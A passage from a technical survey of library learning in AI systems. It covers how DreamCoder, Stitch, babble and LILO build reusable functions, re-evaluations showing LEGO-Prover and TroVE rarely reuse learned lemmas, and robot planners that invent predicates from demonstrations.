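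In a hypothetical example, a fragment of 10 tokens (the individual words and symbols of the code) appears 6 times in the solutions and takes up 60 tokens. Defining it once as a function takes 10 tokens, and calling it 6 times at 2 tokens per call takes 12, for a total of 22. With two uses, the function would still save 6 tokens, but with one use it would add 2. A fragment of only 3 tokens would have to appear at least four times for a function to save any.

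Unlike the token count, DreamCoder's own calculation also includes a penalty for having more functions to choose from. NEO, a system discussed later that learns operations from pairs of images, also penalizes length.

### What people supplied and what DreamCoder built

DreamCoder uses the same learning method in all eight of its domains, but people chose a separate set of starting primitives for each (Ellis, Wong and colleagues, 2021, conference version). One of the standard functions they supplied is "fold", which combines the elements of a list into a single result, such as their sum.

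| Domain | Supplied by people | Built by DreamCoder (examples) |
|---|---|---|
| List processing | "Map", "fold", "length", other list operations, arithmetic, tests such as "is prime" | "Filter", the largest element, the nth largest element |
| Text editing | The same general list functions, plus characters and strings | One library for all the editing tasks |
| Drawing | A pen, loops, arithmetic on angles and distances, a way to save and restore the pen's state | Polygons, circles, spirals, radial symmetry |
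| Block towers | A simulated hand and the same kinds of loops | Arches, staircases, bridges |
| Physics formulas | A few list functions such as "map" and "fold", and arithmetic | Vector sums, inner products, a pattern for inverse-square laws |
| Basic programming | 12 primitives from the 1959 language Lisp, plus recursion | "Fold", "unfold", "map", "filter", "length" |

DreamCoder learned to sort a list in several stages. It first built "filter", which keeps the elements that pass a test. It used "filter" to find the largest element of a list, used that to find the nth largest, and finally used the nth largest to sort. The sorting program contains five function calls and gets the nth largest number for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on. DreamCoder found it in less than ten minutes. Written out in the starting primitives, the same program has 32 calls, and Ellis and colleagues estimate that a brute-force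 search for it would take more than 10^72 years.

In the physics domain, the tasks were 60 laws and mathematical identities from revision sheets for American exams. DreamCoder received numerical examples for each one and had to find the formula. It built vector operations out of the list functions, then a general inverse-square pattern, which it used for both Newton's law of gravitation and Coulomb's law of electric force. Its best run solved 56 of the 60 tasks (93.3%), and the average over five runs was 84.3%. Ellis and colleagues say the system rediscovers these laws, but its task was much easier than the original discoveries because the researchers had already picked out the relevant quantities and used Planck units, in which constants such as Newton's G equal 1.

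Solutions in these domains rely heavily on "map" and "fold", both of which people had supplied. A NeurIPS peer reviewer had raised this issue about EC2, DreamCoder's predecessor. The reviewer wanted an analysis of how the initial primitives affected the results, and noted that they included "length", which a programmer can define with "fold".

In an experiment with basic programming, Ellis and colleagues removed "map", "fold" and "length" from DreamCoder's starting functions. They left only "if", "=", ">", "+", "−", 0, 1 and five elementary operations and constants for lists, and supplied recursion, which lets a function call itself. DreamCoder solved all 20 tasks, which were exercises of the kind found in introductory programming courses. It first built "fold", then its counterpart "unfold", which generates a list from a starting value, and defined its other list functions in terms of these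 two. Programmers already knew this style as "origami programming". EC2, which uses a simpler method to find shared code, built 14 functions to DreamCoder's 11. Its functions were more specialised, and it couldn't solve the harder exercises, which involve combining two lists.

The experiment took about five days on 64 processors to reinvent standard textbook programming functions. Ellis and colleagues conclude that learning so much from so little is "unlikely to be our best route to AI". They prefer to supply general-purpose primitives by hand and have the system learn the specialised ones.

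### How much the library helps

The clearest comparison with hand-written vocabularies comes from text editing. DreamCoder trained on 128 automatically generated tasks, then attempted 108 problems from a 2017 program-synthesis competition. With ten minutes per problem, it solved 3.7% before training and 79.6% afterwards. With the full computing time the competition allowed, it solved 84.3%, slightly more than the best competitor's 82.4%. The competition supplied a different hand-made set of primitives for each problem, while DreamCoder used a single learned library for all of them.

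The untrained system lacked both the library and the trained network, so the rise from 3.7% doesn't show how much the library contributed. Ellis and colleagues therefore tested the system with each one removed in turn. On drawings and block towers, neither version solved more than 60% of the new tasks, while the full system solved nearly 100%. They also tested versions that saved whole solutions as new functions without looking for shared parts. In every domain, the full system solved at least as many tasks as the best alternative.

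In another domain, DreamCoder saw five prices, such as $5.70 and $3.40, and had to infer a pattern that could generate more. The full system produced $2.40 and $3.30, but the version without library learning produced "$5=50", apparently because its pattern allowed any character in place of the decimal point.

Grand, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *LILO*, tested finished libraries by themselves. They froze each library and ran the same timed search with it, without any help from task descriptions. DreamCoder's library raised the share of solved tasks from 22.0% to 41.6% on string editing, from 29.1% to 91.6% on questions about CLEVR scenes, and from 0.9% to 30.6% on drawings. (Their version of DreamCoder had also learned from descriptions of the tasks, and used a newer compression method.)

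The choice of tasks may exaggerate these benefits. Zenkner, Dierkes and colleagues (2024), in *AbstractBeam*, point out that DreamCoder's test domains contain groups of tasks that differ by only one number, such as "add 1" and "add 2". Finding a useful function for such a group is easy. They added library learning to LambdaBeam, an existing program-writing system, and tested it on list tasks not designed to contain repetition. The version with a library still solved more tasks, in less time and with fewer attempts, so near-duplicate tasks can't explain the whole effect.

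### Whether people can read the functions

A programmer can expand any function in DreamCoder's library into the starting primitives, so the library's learned abstractions do not exist only as network weights. Unlike the ORANGE vector in NS-CL, DreamCoder's "filter" is readable, so a programmer can predict what it will do to a new list and correct it if necessary.

However, expanding a function doesn't always make it easy to understand. Ellis and colleagues call the 32-call version of the sorting program "long and cryptic". The short version is readable mainly because the functions it calls have names like "filter", which the researchers added after studying DreamCoder's unnamed code. In the 2021 paper, they also concede that some of the drawing functions, which they labelled "s-curve" and "arc", "may be less interpretable", even though the system used them in many drawings. Grand and colleagues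 add that reading such a library takes knowledge of both the domain and lambda calculus, the formal notation in which the functions are written.

The objective explains why some functions are hard to name. It takes account of how long a piece of code is and how often it occurs, but not of whether it corresponds to any idea that people have. Bowers, Olausson and colleagues (2022), in *Top-Down Synthesis for Library Learning*, illustrate their compression method with three short programs that contain these expressions:

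```
3 + (2 + 4) × 2
3 + 4 × (3 + x)
2 × (3 + x × (2 + 1))
```

The best new function for these programs is 3 + a × b, although a mathematician would have no reason to name it. All three programs contain "3", "+" and "×" in this arrangement, for a total of nine symbols. Three calls to the new function take three symbols and its definition takes five, so the function saves one symbol on this simple count.

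DreamCoder also stores some of what it learns in its network rather than in the library. The network learns which functions suit a task and how they usually fit together. In one test, it learned to avoid pointless steps such as adding zero, which appeared in 2.5% of the programs it generated, compared with 31.9% under a more conventional training method. Designers of hand-written languages often state such restrictions as explicit rules, but DreamCoder holds them only in the network's weights.

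### Whether the functions transfer

The results on new tasks are good evidence that the learned functions transfer within a domain. A function such as "filter" does the same thing in every program that calls it, because its code doesn't change. The text-editing functions also worked on competition problems from a different source than the training tasks.

No published experiment seems to have taken a library that DreamCoder learned in one domain and used it in another. Ellis and colleagues trained a separate library for each domain. They mention a single library for many domains as a possible next step, and in the 2021 paper they advise against mixing tasks that need different abstractions. For example, functions learned from easy list problems would not help with hard problems about graphs.

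The DreamCoder experiments came close to testing whether learned functions transfer between domains. DreamCoder built "map" and "fold" in the programming exercises, but the physics experiment started with hand-written versions of the same functions. Using the learned versions there would very probably have worked, since they do the same thing.

### Stitch and babble

DreamCoder's way of finding shared code becomes slow when there are many long programs. Bowers and colleagues built Stitch, which searches for the functions directly. It starts with a blank function and fills it in one piece at a time, tracking every place in the programs where the partial function fits. Adding a piece never increases the number of these places, so Stitch can calculate the most code that any completed version could save. If it has already found a function that saves more, it drops the partial one. Stitch produced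 libraries of similar quality to DreamCoder's, but ran 1,000 to 10,000 times faster and used about a hundredth of the memory.

A method that compares only the form of code misses some similarities that people notice at once. For example, a programmer can see that 2 + 1 and 1 + 3 both add one to a number, because the order of addition doesn't matter. *BABBLE* (Cao, Kunkel and colleagues, 2022) presents babble, a system developed at about the same time as Stitch. People supply such facts to babble as equations, and it looks for shared code in all the programs that are equivalent under these equations.

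The babble paper's main example has three programs that draw polygons, with a total of 208 nodes. A node is one element of a program's syntax tree, such as an operation or a number. A single new function, which draws a regular polygon with any size and number of sides, cuts the total to 72 nodes, including the function's definition. The original programs contained some unnecessary steps that scaled a hexagon by a factor of 1. Removing these steps reduced the programs to 196 nodes, but a method that compares form alone could then compress them only to 81, because the unscaled hexagons no longer matched the scaled shapes. Given the equation "any figure equals itself scaled by 1", babble compressed these shorter programs to 72 nodes.

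The effect was similar on a larger scale. For 250 drawings of nuts and bolts, babble reduced the code from 19,009 nodes to 2,059 without equations and to 1,744 with seven equations. Human knowledge of the domain therefore still improved the library, but people supplied it as equations instead of primitives.

The functions babble learned look sensible. For example, it learned a function for a ring of shapes from the drawings of nuts and bolts, and again from drawings of vehicles. But Cao and colleagues suspect that a program generated the nuts-and-bolts drawings from concepts that people had designed, such as "scaled polygon". If so, babble was partly recovering ideas that people had put into the data. Cao and colleagues also chose the functions' names themselves, and they leave it to future user studies to test how readable the libraries are.

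### Names from a language model

LILO, the system that Grand and colleagues built, has a language model do the naming. One model reads descriptions of the tasks and writes programs, and Stitch extracts the shared functions. A second model then sees each function with examples of its use and writes a name and a short description. For string editing, Stitch extracted this unnamed piece of code:

```
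(or 'a' (or 'e' (or 'i' (or 'o' 'u'))))
```

The model named it "vowel_regex" (a regex is a pattern that matches text). LILO could then express a consonant as "not vowel_regex", which other functions used in turn. DreamCoder's kind of search would have trouble finding the vowel pattern, because there are 26^5, or nearly 12 million, ways to choose five letters in order. A language model already has the concept from its training data. The task descriptions also strongly suggested the name, since they contained phrases such as "if there is vowel".

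Names made a difference for the language model as well as for human readers. The figures below are the percentages of new tasks solved, averaged over three runs. "Search" means the system also tried programs systematically, as DreamCoder does.

| Version | String editing | CLEVR questions | Drawing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, no library | 76.1 | 88.7 | 32.1 |
| With unnamed functions | 53.2 | 85.8 | 21.0 |
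| With named functions | 62.9 | 88.0 | 21.0 |
| No library, with search | 76.6 | 96.4 | 37.8 |
| Named functions, with search (full LILO) | 77.1 | 96.8 | 49.0 |

Unnamed functions made the model worse in all three domains. Grand and colleagues found that the model struggled to use them in the right places, and compared the effect to deliberately obscured code. Adding names and descriptions recovered 9.7 points on string editing and 2.3 on CLEVR, but none on drawing. Even with names, the model did no better than it had without a library. The library helped only when combined with search. The gain was clear only on drawing, and its size is uncertain because the results varied so much between runs.

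In the test with frozen libraries, a search with no language model used LILO's library to solve 64.3% of the string-editing tasks, 92.6% of the CLEVR questions and 41.1% of the drawings, more in each case than with DreamCoder's library. LILO's CLEVR library included learned functions for filtering objects by size, colour, shape and material, whereas people had written NS-CL's "filter" operation by hand.

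Some of the names and descriptions were unclear or wrong. Two functions that draw polygons got names about moving and rotating in a loop, which describes the code but not the result. The description of one of them said that a length doubles at each step, when it stays the same. The model wrote the descriptions in sequence and sometimes repeated a statement that was correct for an earlier function but not for the new one. Grand and colleagues discuss selected examples, so it isn't clear how common these errors are. They suggest that the errors may explain why names didn't help with drawing, and propose automatic checks for future versions. Programmers can still check each description against the function's code.

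LILO still uses compression to decide what goes into the library. In LEGO-Prover, the next case, a language model writes the library entries itself, which raises the question of whether the model ever reuses them.

### Learned primitives and Schank's list

Primitives learned by compression can also be compared with primitives that a person designed for the same purpose. In 1972, the AI researcher Roger Schank proposed that a small set of primitive actions underlies all descriptions of events. His list has about eleven, including ATRANS for a transfer of possession, PTRANS for a change of location, MTRANS for passing on information, and INGEST for eating or drinking. Critics called the list arbitrary. In *Do Neurons Dream of Primitive Operators?*, Balogh (2026) tested whether a version of DreamCoder's method would arrive at the same primitives.

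Balogh's system represents an event as a change in a set of facts. "John gave Mary the book" removes the fact (John, has, book) and adds (Mary, has, book). The system starts with four generic operators, which add a fact, remove a fact, move a fact from one person or thing to another, and change a value. Describing the gift with the "move" operator takes five units, one each for the operator, John, Mary, "has" and the book. If many events move a "has" fact, the system creates a special operator with "has" built in, which shortens each description to four units. Defining the new operator takes five units, so it takes five uses to make up for the definition. This operator is equivalent to ATRANS. The system can also merge operators that often occur together, such as a transfer and a change of location for "mail".

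On artificial events, the system found counterparts to ATRANS, PTRANS, MTRANS and, with enough data, INGEST. Balogh had generated these events from templates based largely on Schank's categories, so this result mainly shows that the method works. The harder test used two existing datasets. ATOMIC contains everyday events that crowd workers annotated with their causes and effects, and GLUCOSE contains explanations of events in short stories. The table shows the average number of bits needed to describe an event, where lower is better.

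| Library | Artificial events | ATOMIC | GLUCOSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four generic operators | 30.9 | 35.7 | 33.6 |
| Schank's primitives | 30.1 | 35.7 | 38.9 |
| Learned from the same dataset | 27.6 | 35.0 | 32.2 |
| Learned from the other dataset | – | 35.7 | 33.1 |

Schank's primitives could express 81% of the artificial events but only 9.9% of those in ATOMIC and 31.3% of those in GLUCOSE. Many of the events they couldn't express are changes in what people want or feel, for which Schank had no primitive. Balogh's seven operators cover only six of Schank's primitives, but the others concern actions such as grasping and speaking and wouldn't fill this gap. The learned libraries expressed every event, but this isn't a result of learning, because the four generic operators, which can describe any change of facts, did too.

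The learned operators have readable names, such as "CHANGE_wants" and "CHANGE_feels". Each name combines a generic operator with a label that was already in the data, because Balogh's rules for converting ATOMIC's annotations into facts supplied "wants" and "feels". The system discovered which combinations are common enough to justify their own operator. Balogh anticipates the objection that this amounts to sorting events by label, and replies that an operator stays in the library only if it saves more description length than it adds. That test removes rare combinations, but it doesn't show that "wants" is a better concept than some other way of dividing up the same events. The system still found its counterparts to ATRANS, PTRANS and MTRANS when Balogh supplied only the operators for adding and removing facts, which suggests that the exact starting set matters little here.

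Balogh also tested each library on the other dataset. The library learned on GLUCOSE encoded ATOMIC at 35.7 bits per event, the same as the four generic operators without any learning. The library learned on ATOMIC saved 0.5 bits per event on GLUCOSE, about a third of what a library learned on GLUCOSE saved. Switching libraries increased the encoding by less than one bit per event, which Balogh interprets as a sign that the operators are universal. However, learning on the same dataset had saved little more than that.

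The benefit also almost disappeared on 400 events from the same dataset (ATOMIC) that the system hadn't trained on. The learned library needed 29.6 bits per event and the generic operators needed 29.7. Schank's primitives needed 27.6, although they could express only a tenth of these events. The bit count includes literal descriptions of the other nine tenths, which can evidently be shorter than descriptions that use operators.

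## LEGO-Prover: checking whether learned lemmas are reused

LEGO-Prover is a language-model system that proves theorems and stores the lemmas (small theorems that help prove larger ones) it proves along the way. Anyone who knows the notation can read these lemmas, and a program called Isabelle has checked their proofs. DreamCoder adds a function to its library only if the same code recurs often enough to make up for the length of the definition, but LEGO-Prover has no such test. Researchers who examined how LEGO-Prover used its lemmas found that it almost never used the same one for two problems.

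### How the library grows

LEGO-Prover takes a competition problem and a proof in ordinary English, and translates the proof into Isabelle's formal language. Two groups of processes, the Prover and the Evolver, share the lemma library. The Prover lists lemmas that might help, rewrites the English proof as a series of steps, retrieves stored lemmas that look relevant, and writes a formal proof for Isabelle to check. Meanwhile, the Evolver tries to prove the lemmas on the Prover's list. It also rewrites existing lemmas to make them more useful, for example by replacing specific numbers with variables. A language model does all of this from prompts that contain examples, without further training.

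In one problem, the task is to show that

(2 + 3)(2² + 3²)(2⁴ + 3⁴) … (2⁶⁴ + 3⁶⁴) = 3¹²⁸ − 2¹²⁸

The library supplied a lemma for a product with any number n of these factors:

∏_{k<n} (2^(2^k) + 3^(2^k)) = 3^(2^n) − 2^(2^n)

The proof goes one factor at a time. Multiplying 3^(2^n) − 2^(2^n) by the next factor, 3^(2^n) + 2^(2^n), gives a difference of squares, which is the same formula for n + 1. The problem has seven factors, and 2⁷ = 128, so the answer is 3^128 − 2^128.

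*LEGO-Prover* (2023) reports that the system, using ChatGPT, solved 50.0% of the 244 competition problems in the miniF2F test set and 57.0% of those in a separate validation set. The previous best results were 45.5% and 48.0%. According to the conference paper (Wang and colleagues, 2024), the system generated over 20,000 lemmas, which raised the success rate by 4.9%. The 2023 version gives a smaller gain on the validation set, from 47.1% without the lemma library to 50.4% with it.

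That comparison can't show whether lemmas from one problem help with another, because removing the library also removes the lemmas the system proved for the current problem. Splitting a hard problem into lemmas can help even if they are never reused.

### Use and reuse

Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2025) therefore distinguish use from reuse in *LLM Library Learning Fails*. They count a lemma as used if it appears in a successful proof, and as reused n times if it appears in n + 1 proofs. The lemma about powers of 2 and 3 counts as used, but it would count as reused only if it also appeared in the solution to another problem.

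The researchers ran LEGO-Prover three times with each of several OpenAI models. They could afford the full test set only for GPT-4o-mini, so they ran the more expensive GPT-4o and o3-mini on random subsets. For every lemma the Prover retrieved, they checked whether the successful proof contained the lemma word for word, or at least its name. The name check also finds lemmas whose spacing or comments the model has changed.

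| Model | Share of test set | Successful proofs | Containing a lemma verbatim | Containing a lemma's name | Lemmas reused verbatim | Lemmas reused by name |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 189 | 13 | 47 | 0 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 20% | 43 | 2 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 10% | 21 | 4 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| o3-mini | 10% | 20 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

About a quarter of GPT-4o-mini's successful proofs contain the name of a lemma, so the models could use lemmas. But no lemma appeared verbatim in more than one of these proofs. The only reuse by name was in a faulty step that LEGO-Prover's hand-written correction rules replaced, so it isn't in the final proof.

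*Library Learning Doesn't* (Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si, 2024), an earlier paper by the same researchers, found much the same in the records that LEGO-Prover's designers published. Of the more than 20,000 lemmas, only 1,233 reached the Prover in the final attempt at a problem it solved. One of these appeared verbatim in two solutions, and none appeared in three.

LEGO-Prover's designers had acknowledged that many lemmas couldn't be reused directly, but called them "very helpful as reference examples". A model might copy most of a lemma and change a few details, as a programmer adapts old code. To detect this "soft" use, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues measured how much of a lemma L survives in a proof P:

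soft use(L, P) = |LCS(L, P)| / |L|

The longest common subsequence (LCS) is the longest series of words and symbols that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. If 48 of a lemma's 50 words and symbols appear in the proof in order, the score is 0.96. Extra text in the proof does not lower the score, however long it is.

The lemma about powers of 2 and 3 scored 0.96 in the proof above because the model copied it almost exactly. Another lemma the Prover retrieved for this problem, k¹² = (k⁶)², scored about 0.7. A third, about the function 4^x + 6^x + 9^x, scored 0.38 even though it is unrelated to the problem, so a low score is little evidence that a lemma was reused.

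A problem shows soft reuse if its solution and another problem's solution both score above a threshold for the same lemma. At a threshold of 0.7, soft reuse was close to zero. At the threshold where it reached zero, 30–40% of the solved problems still showed soft use. The researchers also compared the lemmas that the Prover had retrieved with library lemmas it hadn't retrieved. The retrieved lemmas were more likely to score high in one proof, but no more likely to score high in two.

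This measure would miss a model that took an idea from a lemma but expressed it in completely different words. *Is This LLM Library Learning?* (Berlot-Attwell, Sesterhenn and colleagues, 2026) later used embeddings to compare the meanings of lemmas and proofs. A lemma was typically similar to one proof and much less similar to the next closest.

The 2026 study also tested two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-14B, and found one successful case of reuse. With Llama, LEGO-Prover proved that a^(mn) = (a^m)^n and used this lemma verbatim in two proofs. Only one lemma's name appeared in more than two proofs, and that lemma just restates its own definition, since it defines f(x) as 5x + 4 and then proves that 5x + 4 = f(x).

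### Where the higher scores came from

If LEGO-Prover hardly ever reuses its lemmas, something else must explain its higher scores. Its designers compared it with Draft-Sketch-Prove, a simpler method that prompts a model to turn the English proof directly into a formal one, and gave both systems the same number of attempts per problem. But each LEGO-Prover attempt uses much more compute, because the Prover has extra steps and the Evolver runs alongside it. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues estimate that an attempt takes 5.8 times as much compute with GPT-4o-mini, 5.9 times with GPT-4o and 14.2 times with o3-mini.

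They then limited LEGO-Prover to the compute Draft-Sketch-Prove had used. With GPT-4o-mini, this meant 17 attempts per problem instead of 100. The table shows the percentage of problems solved, averaged over three runs. The last two rows come from the 2026 study.

| Model | Share of test set | Draft-Sketch-Prove | LEGO-Prover, same attempts | LEGO-Prover, same compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 35.9 | 25.8 | 17.5 |
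| GPT-4o | 20% | 23.1 | 29.3 | 23.8 |
| o3-mini | 10% | 19.4 | 27.8 | 15.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 10% | 20.8 | 30.6 | 15.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 8.2 | 29.0 | 15.7 |

With the same number of attempts, LEGO-Prover did better than Draft-Sketch-Prove for every model except GPT-4o-mini. With the same compute, it kept a clear advantage only with Llama. LEGO-Prover's library might need time to grow, so the researchers also tried giving Draft-Sketch-Prove more attempts instead of giving LEGO-Prover fewer. Draft-Sketch-Prove then usually matched or beat LEGO-Prover, and with Llama it closed more than half of the gap.

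Berlot-Attwell and colleagues tested whether reuse explained the rest of that gap by running a version of LEGO-Prover that could build lemmas for each problem but couldn't share them between problems. With Llama, it solved 30.9% of the test set, against 29.0% for the normal version, so sharing didn't help, even indirectly through the Evolver. The researchers suggest that Llama may be better at improving a proof than at writing one from scratch.

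### Reuse in two other systems

TroVE, from 2024, solves mathematical word problems by writing Python programs. It makes 15 attempts at each problem. In five it doesn't use its library, in five it writes a new function for the library, and in five it can use functions already there. It then selects the most common answer.

In a 2024 paper, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues ran TroVE on 3,201 questions from the MATH benchmark. Its final libraries contained only 15 learned functions. Two of them, which test for prime numbers and perfect squares, were reused in correct solutions, three times in total. When the researchers replaced the five attempts that could use the library with other kinds of attempt, accuracy rose in three of the four subjects they tested, including from 25.8% to 29.0% in number theory.

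As with LEGO-Prover, the original comparison was uneven, because the baseline made only five attempts per problem while TroVE made 15. The baseline scored 12% on MATH and TroVE scored 22%. *A Compute-Matched Re-Evaluation of TroVE on MATH* (2025) gave the baseline 15 attempts too, and the baseline scored 24%.

TroVE does reuse functions on some other tasks. On word problems about tables, the 2026 study found thousands of correct attempts that called library functions, such as one that calculates the total cost of a purchase. The study counted every correct attempt that could use the library, whether or not TroVE chose its answer, so its figures are higher than a count of final solutions would be. Despite this reuse, TroVE with Llama solved 57.2% of these problems, while 15 direct attempts solved 64.1%.

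Many of TroVE's functions do very little. One divides one number by another and rounds down. Another is clearly named "is_cube" but tests whether x³ = x, which is true only for −1, 0 and 1, so it returns false for 8 even though 8 is 2³.

AgentOptimizer, also from 2024, builds its library on a set of training problems and then uses it on new ones. It reused functions regularly, but this didn't improve its results. On geometry problems with GPT-4o, it scored 64.2% and cost $11.22, including building the library. The same kind of agent without a library scored 66.3% for $1.28. Most of the functions were simple wrappers around a Python package for symbolic mathematics that the model could already use.

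### Readable lemmas that fit one problem

LEGO-Prover's lemmas pass the first of the three tests described at the start, because a person can say what they mean and Isabelle has checked that they are true. They nearly always fail the second, transfer to new tasks of the same kind. NS-CL's ORANGE vector fails the first test because nobody can read it, but it worked on larger scenes and in a second task. An abstraction that people can understand therefore isn't necessarily one that a system can reuse, and vice versa.

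A lemma remains true in the next problem, of course, but it may not be any use there. The lemma about powers of 2 and 3 works for any number of factors, but only for those two bases. A mathematician would probably state it for any a and b:

(a − b) · ∏_{k<n} (a^(2^k) + b^(2^k)) = a^(2^n) − b^(2^n)

The Evolver's instructions include replacing specific numbers with variables, but the version in the library kept 2 and 3. The system did not require a lemma to be useful twice before adding it to the library. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues recommend combining language models with the kind of symbolic compression LILO uses, or training models to write reusable code.

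The evidence is limited because the 2025 paper studied only one system in detail and tested the more expensive models on very small subsets. Ten per cent of the test set is about 24 problems, so o3-mini's scores of 19.4% and 15.3% differ by about one problem per run. With LEGO-Prover, o3-mini solved only about seven problems per run, which left little opportunity for reuse. GPT-4o-mini's 63 or so successes per run are better evidence, but competition problems vary so much that even a good library might rarely have a lemma that fits two of them. The researchers raise a similar concern about MATH, where Python's standard packages already cover most of what the problems have in common. They propose building a test set from a known library, so that there is definitely something to reuse.

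LEGO-Prover also did much worse in the new runs than in the original paper. It solved 25.8% of the test problems with GPT-4o-mini, compared with the 50.0% that its designers reported with an older model. Rewording the prompts didn't explain the difference. The comparison at equal compute depends on the new runs, but the published records from the original runs show the same lack of reuse.

The models in these experiments are all much weaker than the best ones of late 2026, so the results can't rule out that a current model might write more general lemmas and recognise when to use them.

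### Two later systems that report reuse

*Test-Time Learning with an Evolving Library* (Xu, Sordoni and colleagues, 2026) introduced EvoLib, which saves two kinds of entry as it works through a set of problems. Skills are pieces of a solution, such as Python functions, and insights are lessons in plain English. One insight is that a robot with two free grippers should pick up two objects before leaving a room. When a new entry closely resembles an old one, the model tries to merge them into a more general version. On one set of programming tasks, merging kept the library below 2,000 entries after 5,000 rounds, compared with over 4,000 without it.

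EvoLib gives more weight to entries that seem to help. For each problem where an entry appeared, it compares the scores of solutions written with and without the entry in the prompt, then averages the differences across problems. This comes closer to measuring usefulness than checking for copied text does, but the scores come from the model's own evaluation. On the programming tasks, the model's tests often rejected correct programs.

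EvoLib did worse with a separate library for each problem than with a shared library, especially with larger budgets. This is the main evidence for reuse, and a similar comparison with Llama and LEGO-Prover had the opposite result. It suggests that lessons from one problem helped with others, although it doesn't show how many problems used a given entry.

In a comparison that also controlled for compute, EvoLib solved 40.8% of the same programming tasks, compared with 37.2% for generating many independent solutions and choosing the best. Xu and colleagues counted each output token as four input tokens, in line with typical prices. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues counted all tokens equally for open models. By that count, EvoLib used about a third more tokens than the independent attempts, so its advantage may depend partly on how researchers measure compute.

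*Super Library Agent*, by Sung, Lee and colleagues (2026), measures reuse directly. Their system writes a series of related applications, moves the code they share into a library, and edits the earlier applications to use it. Reuse is easy to count because each application has to import the components it needs. After the system had built eight websites, the library contained 13.3 components on average, about 11 of which were imported by at least three of the websites. Typical examples were a navigation bar and a function for filtering lists. Websites have much more in common than competition problems do, so there was more to reuse.

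Sung and colleagues separately report the cost of running the models and don't give each method the same budget. This matters less than it did for LEGO-Prover, because the main benefit they report is less code. The websites passed about as many tests as ones written independently (77.2% and 76.0%), with 9% less code in total. Some of that saving came from removing duplicate code within each website, which doesn't require a shared library. In a separate test, an agent given a finished library before writing eight websites scored 84.4%, against 81.0% without it. Unequal compute could account for some of that gain.

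The library made a bigger difference when the researchers asked for the same change in behaviour across several websites. An agent had to add 256 lines of code with the shared library and 936 without it, and the new behaviour worked about equally often either way. The researchers tested only one round of changes, on websites that had no real users.

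## Robot planning: predicates invented from demonstrations

DreamCoder and LEGO-Prover build their abstractions out of code or formal statements, so a person can at least read the result. To plan, a robot has to turn measurements, such as the position of its hand and the coordinates of a cup, into facts such as "the hand is empty". Engineers have usually decided which facts matter and written a test for each one. Several recent systems learn both from demonstrations or from the robot's own attempts, and in some of them the only definition of a fact is a neural network.

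### What a planner does with predicates

Suppose a four-legged robot with an arm has to fetch an object from a high place and drop it into a container. It has to position a platform, climb onto it, look at the object, grasp it and carry it to the container. At every step there are infinitely many places the robot could stand, so a search through exact movements would take far too long. A planner can choose the order of the actions first and the exact positions later, but it then needs a description of when each action is possible and what that action changes.

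An operator records this information in terms of predicates. Li, Silver and colleagues (2025), in *Bilevel Learning for Bilevel Planning*, give this operator for grasping (the question marks indicate variables):

```
Grasp(?robot, ?target)
  Preconditions:   HandEmpty(?robot), HandSees(?robot, ?target)
  Add effects:     Holding(?robot, ?target)
  Delete effects:  HandEmpty(?robot), HandSees(?robot, ?target)
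```

The robot can grasp a target only if its hand is empty and the camera on its hand can see the target. After the grasp, the predicate "holding" is true and the two preconditions are false. A standard planner can chain such operators by matching the effects of one action to the preconditions of another. The operator doesn't mention any particular object, so it works as well with five targets as with one. Good abstractions also carry over to situations with different low-level details, as LIS, a robotics group at MIT, points out in an introduction to the subject.

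Bilevel planning combines this symbolic search with a search for exact movements. The symbolic planner proposes a sequence of actions and objects, and a learned component called a sampler suggests the missing numbers, such as the coordinates of where to stand. The system simulates each action and uses the predicates to check whether the expected effects occurred. If they didn't, it tries other numbers or another sequence. In a task where satellites take readings of targets, Li and colleagues found that skipping this check reduced success on new tasks from 93.2% to 16.8%.

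A predicate needs to appear in the operators and have a test that works on measurements. If the only predicates are those that define the goal, planning can become impractically slow.

### Searching a hand-written grammar

Silver, Chitnis and colleagues (2023), in *Predicate Invention for Bilevel Planning*, replaced the hand-written list of predicates with a hand-written grammar for generating them. For stacking blocks, Silver and colleagues start with "On" and "OnTable" and let the system invent what is missing. A grammar with "not" and "for all" can, for example, define a block b with nothing on top of it:

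Clear(b) = ∀x ¬On(x, b)

The system generates many candidate predicates and searches for a set that makes planning easy. Measuring the planning time for every possible set would take too long, so it uses a score that is faster to compute. A set scores well if its operators reproduce the demonstrated plans and the planner finds those plans without examining many alternatives.

People can read these definitions, but the grammar can express only fairly simple ones. When Li and colleagues tested the method in five new simulated domains, it solved no tasks. They couldn't apply it in a sixth, where the robot perceives objects as clouds of 3D points instead of a few numbers.

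### Guessing the effects before learning the meaning

Li and colleagues' own system, IVNTR, uses neural networks as the tests, so it can handle point clouds as well as positions. An ordinary classifier learns from labelled examples, but the demonstrations contain no labels for facts such as "the hand sees the target", and the system isn't given such facts in advance. IVNTR first guesses how each action affects an unknown predicate, then checks whether a network can find something in the measurements that changes that way.

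The guess is an effect vector with one entry per action. An entry δ is +1 if the action makes the predicate true, −1 if it makes the predicate false, and 0 if it leaves the predicate unchanged. With four actions there are 3⁴ = 81 possible vectors, and with the ten actions in the fetching task there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049.

Each vector supplies training labels. For an entry of +1, the network should output 0 before the action and 1 after it. For an entry of −1, it should output 1 before and 0 after. For an entry of 0, it can output any value, as long as the value is the same before and after. The output should also stay the same for objects that the action doesn't involve, so looking at one target shouldn't change whether the hand sees another.

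Suppose the actions are Gaze, Grasp and two others, and IVNTR tries the guess [+1, +1, 0, 0], meaning that Gaze and Grasp both make the predicate true. In the demonstrations, Grasp comes straight after Gaze. The table compares the labels from this guess with the labels from two other guesses.

| Guess | Before Gaze | Between Gaze and Grasp | After Grasp |
|---|---|---|---|
| [+1, +1, 0, 0] | False | True (after Gaze) and false (before Grasp) | True |
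| [+1, −1, 0, 0] | False | True | False |
| [+1, 0, 0, 0] | False | True | True |

The first guess requires the network to give two different answers for the same state. Its best output is 0.5, which gives a loss of −ln 0.5, or about 0.69, on each of the two labels under the usual cross-entropy loss, however long the network trains. The second guess is consistent, and it matches "HandSees" in the operator above, assuming that Gaze makes "HandSees" true. The third guess is also consistent, at least for these two actions.

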